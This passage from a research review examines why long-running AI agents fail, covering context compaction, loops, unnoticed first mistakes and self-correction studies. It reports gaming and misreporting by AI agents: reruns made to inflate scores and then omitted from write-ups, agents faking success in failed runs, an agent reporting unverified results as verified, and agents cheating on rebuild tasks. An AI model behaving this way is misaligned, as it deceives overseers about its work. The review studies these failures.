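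The projections to well-known benchmarks don't follow from the stated method either. Mittal gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on hundred-step ones. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%, and to the hundredth it is practically zero. Success rates of 42% over eight steps and 24% over a hundred would require per-step reliabilities of about 0.90 and nearly 0.99, respectively. The published figures could be averages over models and tasks with very different reliabilities, since the most reliable ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks, but the paper doesn't describe them that way.

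### What compaction loses

Harnesses usually compact old steps into a summary rather than just cutting them off. In Claude Code, Codex and several other coding agents, each new summary builds on the previous one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that a series of summaries can therefore only discard more information.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used recent models to measure how shortening an agent's history affects its success. They took 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, had a model summarize the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. The agent then completed 56.7% of the tasks on average. It completed 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12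 models they tested, and 59.5% with summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is a harsh test. The programming runs averaged fewer than 9,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), too short for any ordinary harness to compact. The agent was also allowed only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so it had none to spare for looking up what was missing. Some failures may therefore come from the limit on actions.

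In web research, success fell from 53% after an early cut to 35% after a late one, but in programming it rose from 64% to 86%. A research agent's findings exist mainly in the context, so a late cut removes more of them, while a programming agent's progress is mostly in the files it has changed.

Among failed runs, missing information and wrong information were also associated with different failures. Agents were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat completed work when the summary had left out something critical. Summaries that presented a tentative conclusion as settled were more common in runs that ended too early than in runs that used up their budget. These associations don't prove that a particular omission caused a particular failure.

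Results differ for larger projects with a more generous budget. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs and train small models, in runs that took up to ten hours. They varied how soon the harness compacted the context. The timing made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when compaction came early and about 0.60 when it came later. The study used only a few tasks per benchmark and ran each twice, so it could have missed small effects.

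The summaries omitted rules the agents had to follow, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist. Agents rebuilding a program had three rules against cheating: they could not copy the original, use the internet or submit work derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these rules, and the tenth omitted almost two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

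Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real programming sessions. Summaries omitted only 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its files what it is building, but not what a user told it to avoid. Its benchmark score can therefore stay the same even when it loses instructions that matter for safety. Lost instructions did not explain the cheating in the experiments, though, because the agents that cheated had started doing so before the first compaction.

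### Loops

The best-known examples of agents breaking down come from Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, and each task is easy by itself. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model broke down in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops on some side issue, from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not clearly correlate with when the context filled up, so running out of room was probably not the main cause. A misleading entry, however, can do harm even when the context is only half full.

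Agents have since become much better at this. In the current version, they start with $500 and trade for a simulated year, which takes about 2,000 turns according to a talk slide reproduced by AI Engineer (2026). Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard gives GPT-6 Astra an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, with a margin of $1,074. The margin would have been much wider if one of the five had ended with nothing. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. A final balance doesn't show whether an agent looped for a while and then recovered.

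*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that exactly repeats an earlier call and gets exactly the same result. Its "loop rate" is the share of runs with at least one such repeat, so it includes many runs that never got stuck. On a set of programming-style puzzles, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of runs when it could see its full history and in 57% when the harness summarised that history (compaction). Gemini 3.1 Pro looped less, but its rate nearly tripled with compaction.

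Forgetting explains part of this. The researchers took 300 histories and removed the record of the agent's latest tool call from one copy of each. The agent immediately repeated the call 49% of the time without the record and 3% with it. But in a quarter of the runs with compaction, the agent repeated a call that was still in the context word for word. When summaries listed every action already tried, the loop rate was between 52% and 63%, about the same as with ordinary summaries.

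The idea that repetition encourages more repetition has less direct support. It would explain why the agent repeated 81 times that it was waiting for Alex Turner, and it fits Sinha and colleagues' account of models continuing a pattern. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found that agents repeated fewer sequences of actions when random noise disturbed their observations, perhaps because the noise made each step look different. Runs with more repetition also tended to be less successful (correlation −0.69). Neither finding shows that repetition causes more repetition. A stronger test would plant repeated actions in an otherwise sound history, as Sinha and colleagues did with wrong answers.

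Some loops come from the code around the model rather than from what the model reads. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and found 68 faults that could make an agent run without end. In one, the harness kept prompting the model for a plan until it got one in the right format, with no limit on attempts. A cap on retries would fix that.

### Do loops cause failure?

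Runs with loops fail more often. In *DeLoop*, the average failure rate across six models was 59.5% for runs with a loop and 33.4% for runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 48% and 12%. But difficult tasks could produce both loops and failures, and an agent may loop because it has a false belief about its situation.

The loop in the Alex Turner run came from a false belief, and ending it would not have sent the message to the right person. *DeLoop* gives an example of a loop that came from a skipped step. An agent had to count groups of servers on a grid by searching for an unvisited server and then marking it as visited. It ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so it got the same result each time. The loop ended only when the agent marked the server.

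Chen, Singh and colleagues also tested what happens when loops become rarer. When the harness blocked exact repeats, the success rate of Qwen3-8B stayed at 25%. In about 70% of tasks, the model still proposed calls it had already made, as often as before. The researchers then trained the model on its own loops to prefer the action that had eventually broken each loop over the repeated one. This cut the loop rate from 57% to 6% and the average run from 15 steps to fewer than five. Success rose by less than a percentage point, which means that this model's loops mostly wasted steps on tasks it would have failed anyway.

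The same training did help larger models, raising success from 45% to 52% for Qwen3-14B and from 38% to 45% for Qwen3-32B. Perhaps these models, unlike the smallest, could make good use of the steps they saved. The training may also have taught them to choose useful actions more generally, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to fewer loops. *TIDE* (2026) found that larger models loop less than smaller ones of the same family. It concludes that avoiding loops is necessary but not sufficient for an agent to improve during a task.

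A false belief can also spoil a run in which the agent never gets stuck in a loop. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November 2026. The agent suspected all year that it was in a test, and it mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a complaint for an exam question. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It was right that it was in a test, although the suspicion may not have caused the poor trading. A detector that looks for repeated actions would not have flagged this run.

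### Notes, fresh sessions and honest summaries

The simplest remedy for a loop is to interrupt it. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for processing genetic data, automatically sent its agent a message to stop and summarise when the agent kept repeating a tool call. This ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. The agent had typically finished its work but failed to detect this, which is easier to fix than a false belief.

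A more general approach is to keep progress outside the context, in files that the agent can read again. The programming tasks in *CompAct-Bench* give the clearest measurement. The agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, continued either from the original starting point or from the files as they stood at the cut, and in one version it also had a summary:

| Point of the cut | Original files, no history | Saved files, no history | Saved files and a summary |
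|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

The middle column approximates a fresh session, in which an agent takes over the work without seeing how it was done. Saved files alone raised success by 56 percentage points after a late cut. A summary added about 14 points at the two later cuts and nothing at the earliest. A fresh session therefore works fairly well when the files contain most of the progress, but the agent still benefits from knowing which options it has rejected and what remains. Web research gained much more from a summary, because little of the progress was stored elsewhere.

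In tests by Salle and colleagues, saving an agent's full history was no better than saving an ordinary summary. They wrote the history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did no better with the file, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. The map of theorems in the Fermat project differed from a full history because it was organised around what the agents had to decide next.

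Notes can also preserve a mistake. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites several studies in which an agent wrote a false conclusion into its own notes and later relied on it. Few harnesses check their summaries for such mistakes. Among the coding agents whose source code *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined, only Google's Gemini CLI did.

Whether a summary should keep failed attempts is less clear. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest leaving them out, since a failed draft makes the next one more like it. But an attempt may have changed something outside the context, and the agent needs to know about that. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). They stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong meal in a weekly schedule. They then edited the history,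 but the wrong value was still in the plan when one of the two models took over.

After a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, 66% of the next few entries ended up correct, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the right value in the first place lowered the share to 44%, from 50% with the unedited history. Both edits contained the right answer, but the rewritten history hid the fact that the plan still needed correcting. An agent writing its own summary would probably improve less than it did with the truthful note, because it often won't know the right value or even that it made a mistake.

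A second experiment, in a simulation of everyday apps, gave a similar result. When a change to a database had not taken effect, agents completed the whole task 28% of the time after a message reporting success, compared with 45% after a message reporting failure. When the change had taken effect, the success message raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

Together, these results suggest that a summary should record what an attempt changed and how it failed, but leave out the reasoning behind it. No experiment here directly compares that kind of summary with a full record or a clean one over a long run. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries in *CompAct-Bench*, but none of the experiments with planted mistakes or edited histories used the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

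## The case that agents miss their first serious mistake

Experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues showed that agents do better after a truthful note about what went wrong. In an ordinary run nobody supplies that note, so the agent has to find its own mistakes. Long runs may fail mainly because agents are bad at this. An agent would make one serious mistake early on, fail to notice or correct it, and build the rest of its work on the result. If so, how often an agent makes mistakes matters less than what it does after the first one. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, based on a study of 2,518 runs.

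### Marking the first mistake

The runs come from three kinds of work. In 565 of them, an agent fixed or tried to fix a reported problem in a real software repository. In 1,851, it worked on a task by typing commands in a terminal, which Rahman and colleagues call computer use. The other 102 were analyses of biological data. The average run had 28 steps in software, 33 in computer use and 10 in science, and the longest had 200. Most of the agents used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The study therefore describes older agents, on runs that are short compared with the multi-day projects agents carried out in 2026.

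Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it met three conditions. The agent had to be making a decision that changed something, not just reading a file. The decision had to be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. It also had to lead away from any path that could still solve the task. A later step could still offset a mistake, since each step was judged by itself, although the last condition, taken literally, would make every mistake fatal. The annotators agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was.

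The annotators found a first mistake in about 1,120 of the 2,518 runs, and the study's main percentages refer only to these. In 69.5% of them, the agent never completed the task. In 38.5%, it showed no sign of noticing its mistake, and in 72.6%, it kept issuing new actions or declared the task done. All three happened in only 13.7%. Agents that did notice had usually just received an error message. When there was no visible sign of a problem, agents noticed the mistake about one time in seven.

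These figures are not equally reliable. The benchmarks' own scoring determined whether a run succeeded, but language models judged whether the agent had noticed its mistake, and they could consider only what the agent had put in writing. Rahman and colleagues call the findings on recovery and noticing "directional" because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study. The mistakes are also hard for an outside reader to find. The best of six leading models pinpointed the first mistake in fewer than a third of the failed software and computer-use runs.

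Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured how early such mistakes happen and how long they stay hidden in 1,184 failed runs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people read each run and decided every label. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The error that decided its outcome came at step 7, and the first outward sign of trouble at step 16. They also marked the point after which the agent made no successful correction, which they call lock-in, though recovery may still have been possible after it. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, although in 239 runs it was more than ten. The study used the same terminal benchmark as Rahman and colleagues and shares five of its seven models with theirs, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

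One of these runs shows how a mistake can stay hidden. An agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository's directory. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page of the site in the wrong directory. No error appeared until step 23, when the agent tried to add the finished pages to the repository and found that it was outside the repository. Each step in between would have been reasonable in the right directory.

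### How mistakes spread

Mistakes in these runs came in clusters, not at the constant rate used in the compounding formula. In software, Rahman and colleagues found that a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Some of this gap may come from pooling easy and hard tasks, as with the falling hazard rate, rather than from one mistake causing the next. An agent working on a task that is too hard for it will make frequent mistakes from the start, so many of them will be consecutive by chance.

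The clusters are also fairly short. If the step after a wrong step is also wrong 40.4% of the time, a streak of wrong steps lasts 1.7 steps on average. At 58.1%, it lasts 2.4. Among runs with at least one mistake, software runs had just under three wrong steps on average, and computer-use runs had between seven and eight. Most steps after the first mistake therefore count as correct, even when they build on a situation that the mistake has spoiled.

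Rahman and colleagues had a language model read each run and sort 6,967 mistakes into originating mistakes, which are new, and inherited mistakes, which follow from earlier ones. Originating mistakes made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third, so later mistakes were more likely to be inherited.

First mistakes were more often faults of reasoning and planning than the faulty actions that are easiest to see. Faulty actions, such as rejected commands and pointless repeats, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Faults of reasoning and planning made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. Someone who counted error messages would conclude that the agent was bad at writing commands, when more often it had started with a false assumption or an unworkable plan. A second language model agreed only moderately on which mistakes were inherited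 (a kappa of 0.64), so the direction of these results is more certain than the exact shares.

Many of the failures were silent, meaning that the run ended on a step the annotators had labelled correct. This was true of 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs (a figure caption in the same paper gives 83.5%). That percentage may include runs in which the annotators found no mistake, which would raise it because such runs necessarily end on a correct step. A test of the finished work can still expose a silent failure, but a person who read only the end of the run would usually find nothing wrong.

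### Why software agents often finish anyway

Software agents usually overlooked their first mistake and solved the task regardless. Computer-use agents usually noticed it and still failed.

| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a first mistake | 259 | 829 |
| Share of these that solved the task | 72% | 19% |
| Failed runs that ended on a correct-looking step | 70.7% | 87.6% |
| Failed runs with no identifiable first mistake | 50% | 43% |

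In software, agents missed the mistake in 76% of cases. Rahman and colleagues attribute the high success rate to feedback from the environment. When a test fails, the agent learns that its code is wrong and can change it, even if it never recognises which earlier decision was at fault. A passing test then confirms the repair. The computer-use tasks gave less feedback of this kind. An agent might see an error message, but it often couldn't confirm that a repair had worked. Science agents tended both to miss their mistakes and to fail, although there were few such runs.

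This explanation is plausible, but the study only compares existing benchmarks, and mistakes in software repair may simply be easier to undo. A direct experiment would remove the tests from some software tasks, or add tests to some computer-use tasks, and measure how the rate of rescue changed. The pattern recurred across the four harnesses in the study, which makes it less likely that the design of one harness produced it.

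The overall failure rate of 69.5% mostly reflects computer use, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the runs with a first mistake. If software and computer use had been weighted equally, the rate would have been about 55%.

A more serious problem is that noticing the mistake made little difference to whether a run succeeded. About three-quarters of the software runs succeeded whether or not the agent noticed. In computer use, runs succeeded 18% of the time when the agent noticed and 16% when it didn't. If agents failed mainly because they didn't notice their mistakes, the runs in which they did notice should have succeeded much more often.

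The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest one reason why they didn't. In 24% of failed runs, the agent detected that something had gone wrong but misjudged the cause, and it spent most of its remaining steps trying to repair the wrong problem. These attempts lasted a median of 21 steps and accounted for 39% of all steps agents took after lock-in. Another 28% of failed runs ended mainly in checks that could no longer change the outcome. The agent stopped soon after lock-in in only 18% of failed runs.

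How an agent responds to a warning seems to matter more than whether it gets one. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs. In the successful runs, 92% of agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% in the failed runs. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference in behaviour, because failed runs often became unrecoverable one step after the decisive error, which left those agents very little time to respond.

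### Evidence the agent already had

Agents often had the information they needed to avoid the mistake. Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to information that the agent ignored, forgot or misread, and 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill. Obstacles in the environment caused most of the rest. The most common single cause was an unchecked assumption, at 30.7%. In one run, an agent using a Gemini model had to create a shared directory. It tried to use "sudo", a program that grants administrator rights, but sudo was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, although the error showed only that sudo was missing. It then created the directory in another location, which did not meet the task's requirements.

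Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in their 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering questions. In the 88 runs that allowed the comparison, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through. The wrong result typically appeared another two-thirds of the run later.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent mentioned it but carried on unchanged. In one of these, an agent responsible for checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs, the contrary evidence was already there when the error occurred, so the agent would not have needed a test or an error message to notice it.

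Claude did all the annotation, and no human systematically checked it. In 59% of the 88 runs, Claude placed the origin of the failure within one step of the mistake that human annotators had marked as decisive, and in 37 runs it placed the origin earlier. Some difference is expected because the human annotators looked for the step whose correction would have saved the run, while Claude looked for the earliest deviation that led to the failure.

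The sample contains only failed runs, so the 88% can't be used as the rate at which agents ignore evidence across all runs. A run in which the agent read the contrary evidence, changed course and succeeded would not be in the sample. The same limit applies to the finding that none of the agents' retries and new plans fully removed the error, because most runs with an effective repair would have been left out. Hindsight may also play a part, since a remark that looks decisive to an annotator tracing a known failure may have been one line among hundreds for the agent.

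### Overstated results in research

An agent doing open-ended research has no test for whether its work is good, so it depends heavily on self-verification. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results and rejected both.

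The agents could use a separate reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other was meant to design a method for detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work, a conclusion the expert reviewer called "a huge leap".

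In their own reviews, these agents repeatedly found the papers inadequate, so they did not miss the problem entirely. But they understated how bad the papers were and listed the most damaging flaws alongside minor ones. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several outside AI reviewers. Mostly, though, they corrected details and left the basic approach alone.

The agents were better at catching narrower errors. In five cases a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the lead agent, which had been told to double-check the helpers' work, found the problem every time. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant evidence that the agents hid or distorted results to make their papers look better. The researchers repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw similar failures. The evidence still comes from very few runs, and the reviewers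 knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to write a paper and could not abstain, which may have pushed one of them toward its negative conclusion.

Agents can also misreport results that they know to be weak. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new method of training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

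Both models wrote up their work as if they had succeeded. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score more likely by chance. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. Owen and Bye can't say how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

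Better error detection would not have fixed this, because the models had already identified the problem. Something similar happened in the terminal runs Zhao and colleagues studied. Agents faked success in 26% of the failed runs, and 84% of the faking began at or after lock-in. The faking usually came after the run had gone wrong, so it hid failures more often than it caused them.

### Failures with no turning point

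In 588 of the failed runs, about 43%, Rahman and colleagues' annotators found no single step at which the run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually. One early mistake can therefore explain at most 57% of all failures, and at most half of the software failures, in the study that provides the main support for this explanation.

The other explanations may fit the remaining failures better. Several weak decisions, none clearly wrong by itself, could add up to a failed task. An agent may also lack an ability the task requires, and then the result can be inadequate even when every step is reasonable.

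The number of runs found to have a turning point also depends on how annotators look for one. Zhao and colleagues used hindsight and marked a decisive error in every failed run. Rahman and colleagues' annotators applied stricter rules to the same benchmark and found no first mistake in 43% of failures. Wang and colleagues recorded one main fault in each run, but in 34 of their 95 runs they also found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure. Correcting only the main fault would probably not have saved many of those runs.

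The share of successful runs that contain a mistake also depends on the definition used. Zhao and colleagues counted any error, including small ones that the agent soon corrected, and found that 71% of successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Rahman and colleagues' annotators marked a first mistake in about 30%. The evidence that agents fail to recover therefore concerns only serious mistakes, and agents routinely correct smaller ones.

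All three studies of failed runs were based on finished records. A stronger test would be to restart failed runs from just before the supposed turning point, correct that one step and let the agent continue. If most of these runs then succeeded, the first mistake would have decided the outcome. If many failed again for a different reason, the mistake would have been only the first of several problems.

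## How well agents correct themselves

Agents often fix small mistakes but usually fail to recover from serious ones. Before agents were common, researchers studied whether a language model could improve an answer by checking it again. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on school mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Without outside help, checking again did not improve the models' reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

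Other studies had reported success. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced much of this disagreement to how researchers had set up their experiments. Some had given the model information that no real user would have, such as the correct answer. Others had started from a needlessly weak first answer, which made the second look better. Setting these studies aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks when its only feedback came from prompting the same model. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts the model can check separately.

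Correction did work when the model had reliable external feedback, such as the result of running its code, or when developers had trained it on large amounts of suitable data. The main difficulty was producing good feedback rather than using it. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues still held in their survey that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without an outside check.

### The blind spot

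A model may leave an error in place because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own half-finished answer. A model will usually correct a user who states that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same statement appears in its own answer, it may stop there without correcting it.

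Tsui measured how much accuracy a model loses when the error is its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without reasoning first, which means they failed to fix nearly two-thirds of the errors they could fix when someone else appeared to have made them. The tests ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics.

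The models often had the ability to correct themselves but didn't use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after an error of its own only 4.5% of the time, but 79.3% of the time with "Wait". Tsui traces this to training data. In most of the collections used to train ordinary models, a typical example contains no words like "wait" or "however" that signal a change of mind. In two large collections written by reasoning models, a typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot.

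Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure and chose ones that models could often fix, so the figure doesn't measure how often models miss their own errors in ordinary use. Tsui also collected real errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they missed most of the real errors even when the blind spot could not have been the cause.

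### What happened to 1,403 errors

Agents have more information than a model rereading its answer, because each action returns a result. *When to Intervene?* followed 1,403 errors through 1,259 finished runs. In 986 of the runs, agents using one of three models worked in desktop applications and web browsers. In the other 273, an agent using GPT-5 worked on websites. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every label. The researchers could see the models' labels, which may have influenced them.

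An error counted as recovered once the record showed that the error, or the obstacle it created, was gone. In one run, an agent searching for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the airline's form. It noticed at the next step, and three steps later it reopened the airline's site to restart the search.

Agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%. The rate was 54.8% on the desktop tasks and 32.8% on the web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Agents that noticed an error usually did so within about a step, but the time they took to fix it varied much more.

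In 172 of the recoveries, the agent gave no clear sign of having noticed a problem. An agent might switch back and forth between two product pages, learning nothing new, and then choose the right product anyway. Some of what the study counts as self-correction is therefore ordinary progress that happens to end an unproductive stretch.

The three models on the desktop tasks differed both in how many errors they made and in how many they fixed. The last column follows from the study's counts:

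| Model | Runs | Errors | Share recovered | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as its predecessor and fixed a larger share of them, so it left only a third as many unfixed. In the compounding formula, both changes allow longer runs. The gap in the share fixed was about as large on tasks where all three models made errors (64.4% against 43.8%), so easier tasks don't explain it, though the errors themselves may have differed in difficulty.

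Once an agent had recovered from an error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. When it fixed both errors, the second repair took no longer than the first in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of different-type pairs. These differences may arise because the agent could reuse a fix still in its context, or because it had already shown it could fix that type of error. In the same-type pairs, the first repair had not prevented the agent from making that type of error again.

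### From a repaired error to a finished task

In the 727 runs that contained an error, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

The figures don't show that fixing every error triples the chance of success, because the groups may differ in other ways. An easy task probably makes an agent more likely both to fix its errors and to complete the task. The middle group includes only runs with at least two errors, while the other groups also include runs with one, so the middle group contains more of the runs that were going badly anyway. When a run ends early for some other reason, the agent also has less time to fix its latest error. Fixing every error didn't guarantee success either, since 40% of those runs still failed, and some runs succeeded without it.

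An experiment in *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gives better evidence of cause. It saved the state of agents' runs just after an error and had other agents continue from the same point. At 18 of these points, it compared agents that received a plan for repairing the error with agents that received the exact commands. The exact commands raised the share of errors corrected by 14.4 percentage points, but raised the share of full recoveries, in which the agent also finished the task, by only 3.3 points, a difference small enough to be chance. At least in these tasks, which involved a series of requests to operate software, correcting many more errors did little to help agents finish.

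The gap between repairing errors and finishing tasks also helps explain why agents recovered from about half of the errors here, while Rahman and colleagues found that agents rescued only 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. The first figure measures recovery from individual errors, including brief slips, and the second measures how often agents rescued a whole run after a serious mistake. If an agent had a 55% chance of recovering from each error, independently of the others, it would recover from every error in 30% of runs with two errors and 17% of runs with three. Some of those runs would still fail for other reasons. The tasks also differ, since most of Rahman and colleagues' runs with a first mistake were terminal tasks, on which agents rarely recovered.

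It is also unclear how often the marked first mistake decides a run's outcome. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted two agents from successive points in 107 failed software runs to estimate the chance of success from each point. Four leading models also marked the first mistake in these runs, using Rahman and colleagues' rules. For 66% of the labels, the agent's chance of success did not drop at the marked step, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Models are known to be poor at this task, so human labels may be better. But if human labels have even part of this problem, some runs counted as rescued were never in much danger, and some counted as lost had little chance even before the marked mistake.

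### Newer models and hidden errors

The models in *When to Intervene?* are several generations old, and newer models have been tested on harder errors. Dokme and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol and 11 other models on 129 errors that agents had made in customer service, function-calling tasks and everyday apps. Each error had changed something and still needed repair. Many were hard to notice because the software had accepted the action. For instance, an agent that switched on roaming for the wrong phone line received a message saying the action had succeeded.

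A complete recovery required the agent to correct the error, finish the task and leave protected data intact. In customer service, it also had to tell the user what had gone wrong. GPT-6.1-sol did best, but it recovered completely only 16% of the time by itself and 27% of the time with a repair plan. The averages across all the models were 2% and 5%.

The researchers varied how much help the agents received. The share of errors corrected in the customer-service tasks shows a sharp difference between GPT-6.1-sol and the rest:

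| Help given to the agent | GPT-6.1-sol | The 11 other models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0% |
| Notice that an earlier action was wrong | 29% | 0% |
| Identification of the wrong action | 37% | 0% |
| Plan for repairing the error | 42% | 9% |

A warning made no difference here for 11 of the 12 models, even when it identified the exact action. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which improved somewhat with each extra piece of information.

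No agent could have scored 100% on this test, because 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix. The researchers found no fix for another 57. When it had a plan, GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered from 13 of the 18 customer-service errors with a known fix.

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could recover from their own failures on long desktop tasks. The researchers located the decisive error in 619 failed runs and removed any unrelated earlier mistakes. The same agent then resumed between zero and 25 steps after the error, with no warning that anything was wrong. The agents included GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3.

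Across all agents and starting points, the highest rate of recognising a problem was 44.0%, by Claude Opus 4.8. The highest completion rate was 25.5%, by GPT 5.5, even though an agent needed to succeed in only one of three attempts. Noticing the error made little difference to completion. On average, agents completed the task in 15.6% of runs where they noticed the error and 12.2% of runs where they didn't. In the original runs, many agents had little chance to notice, because the median error took 17 steps to become visible and in 60% of cases the first clear evidence came at the last step.

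These low rates don't mean that newer agents are worse at correcting themselves than the older agents in *When to Intervene?* were. Hu and colleagues used only failed runs, so their test excluded any error that an agent fixed on its way to success. Dokme and colleagues selected errors that had left lasting changes. Agents probably did better in the older study mainly because many of its errors were easier to see and undo, such as text in the wrong box. None of the three studies includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

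### Training agents to recover

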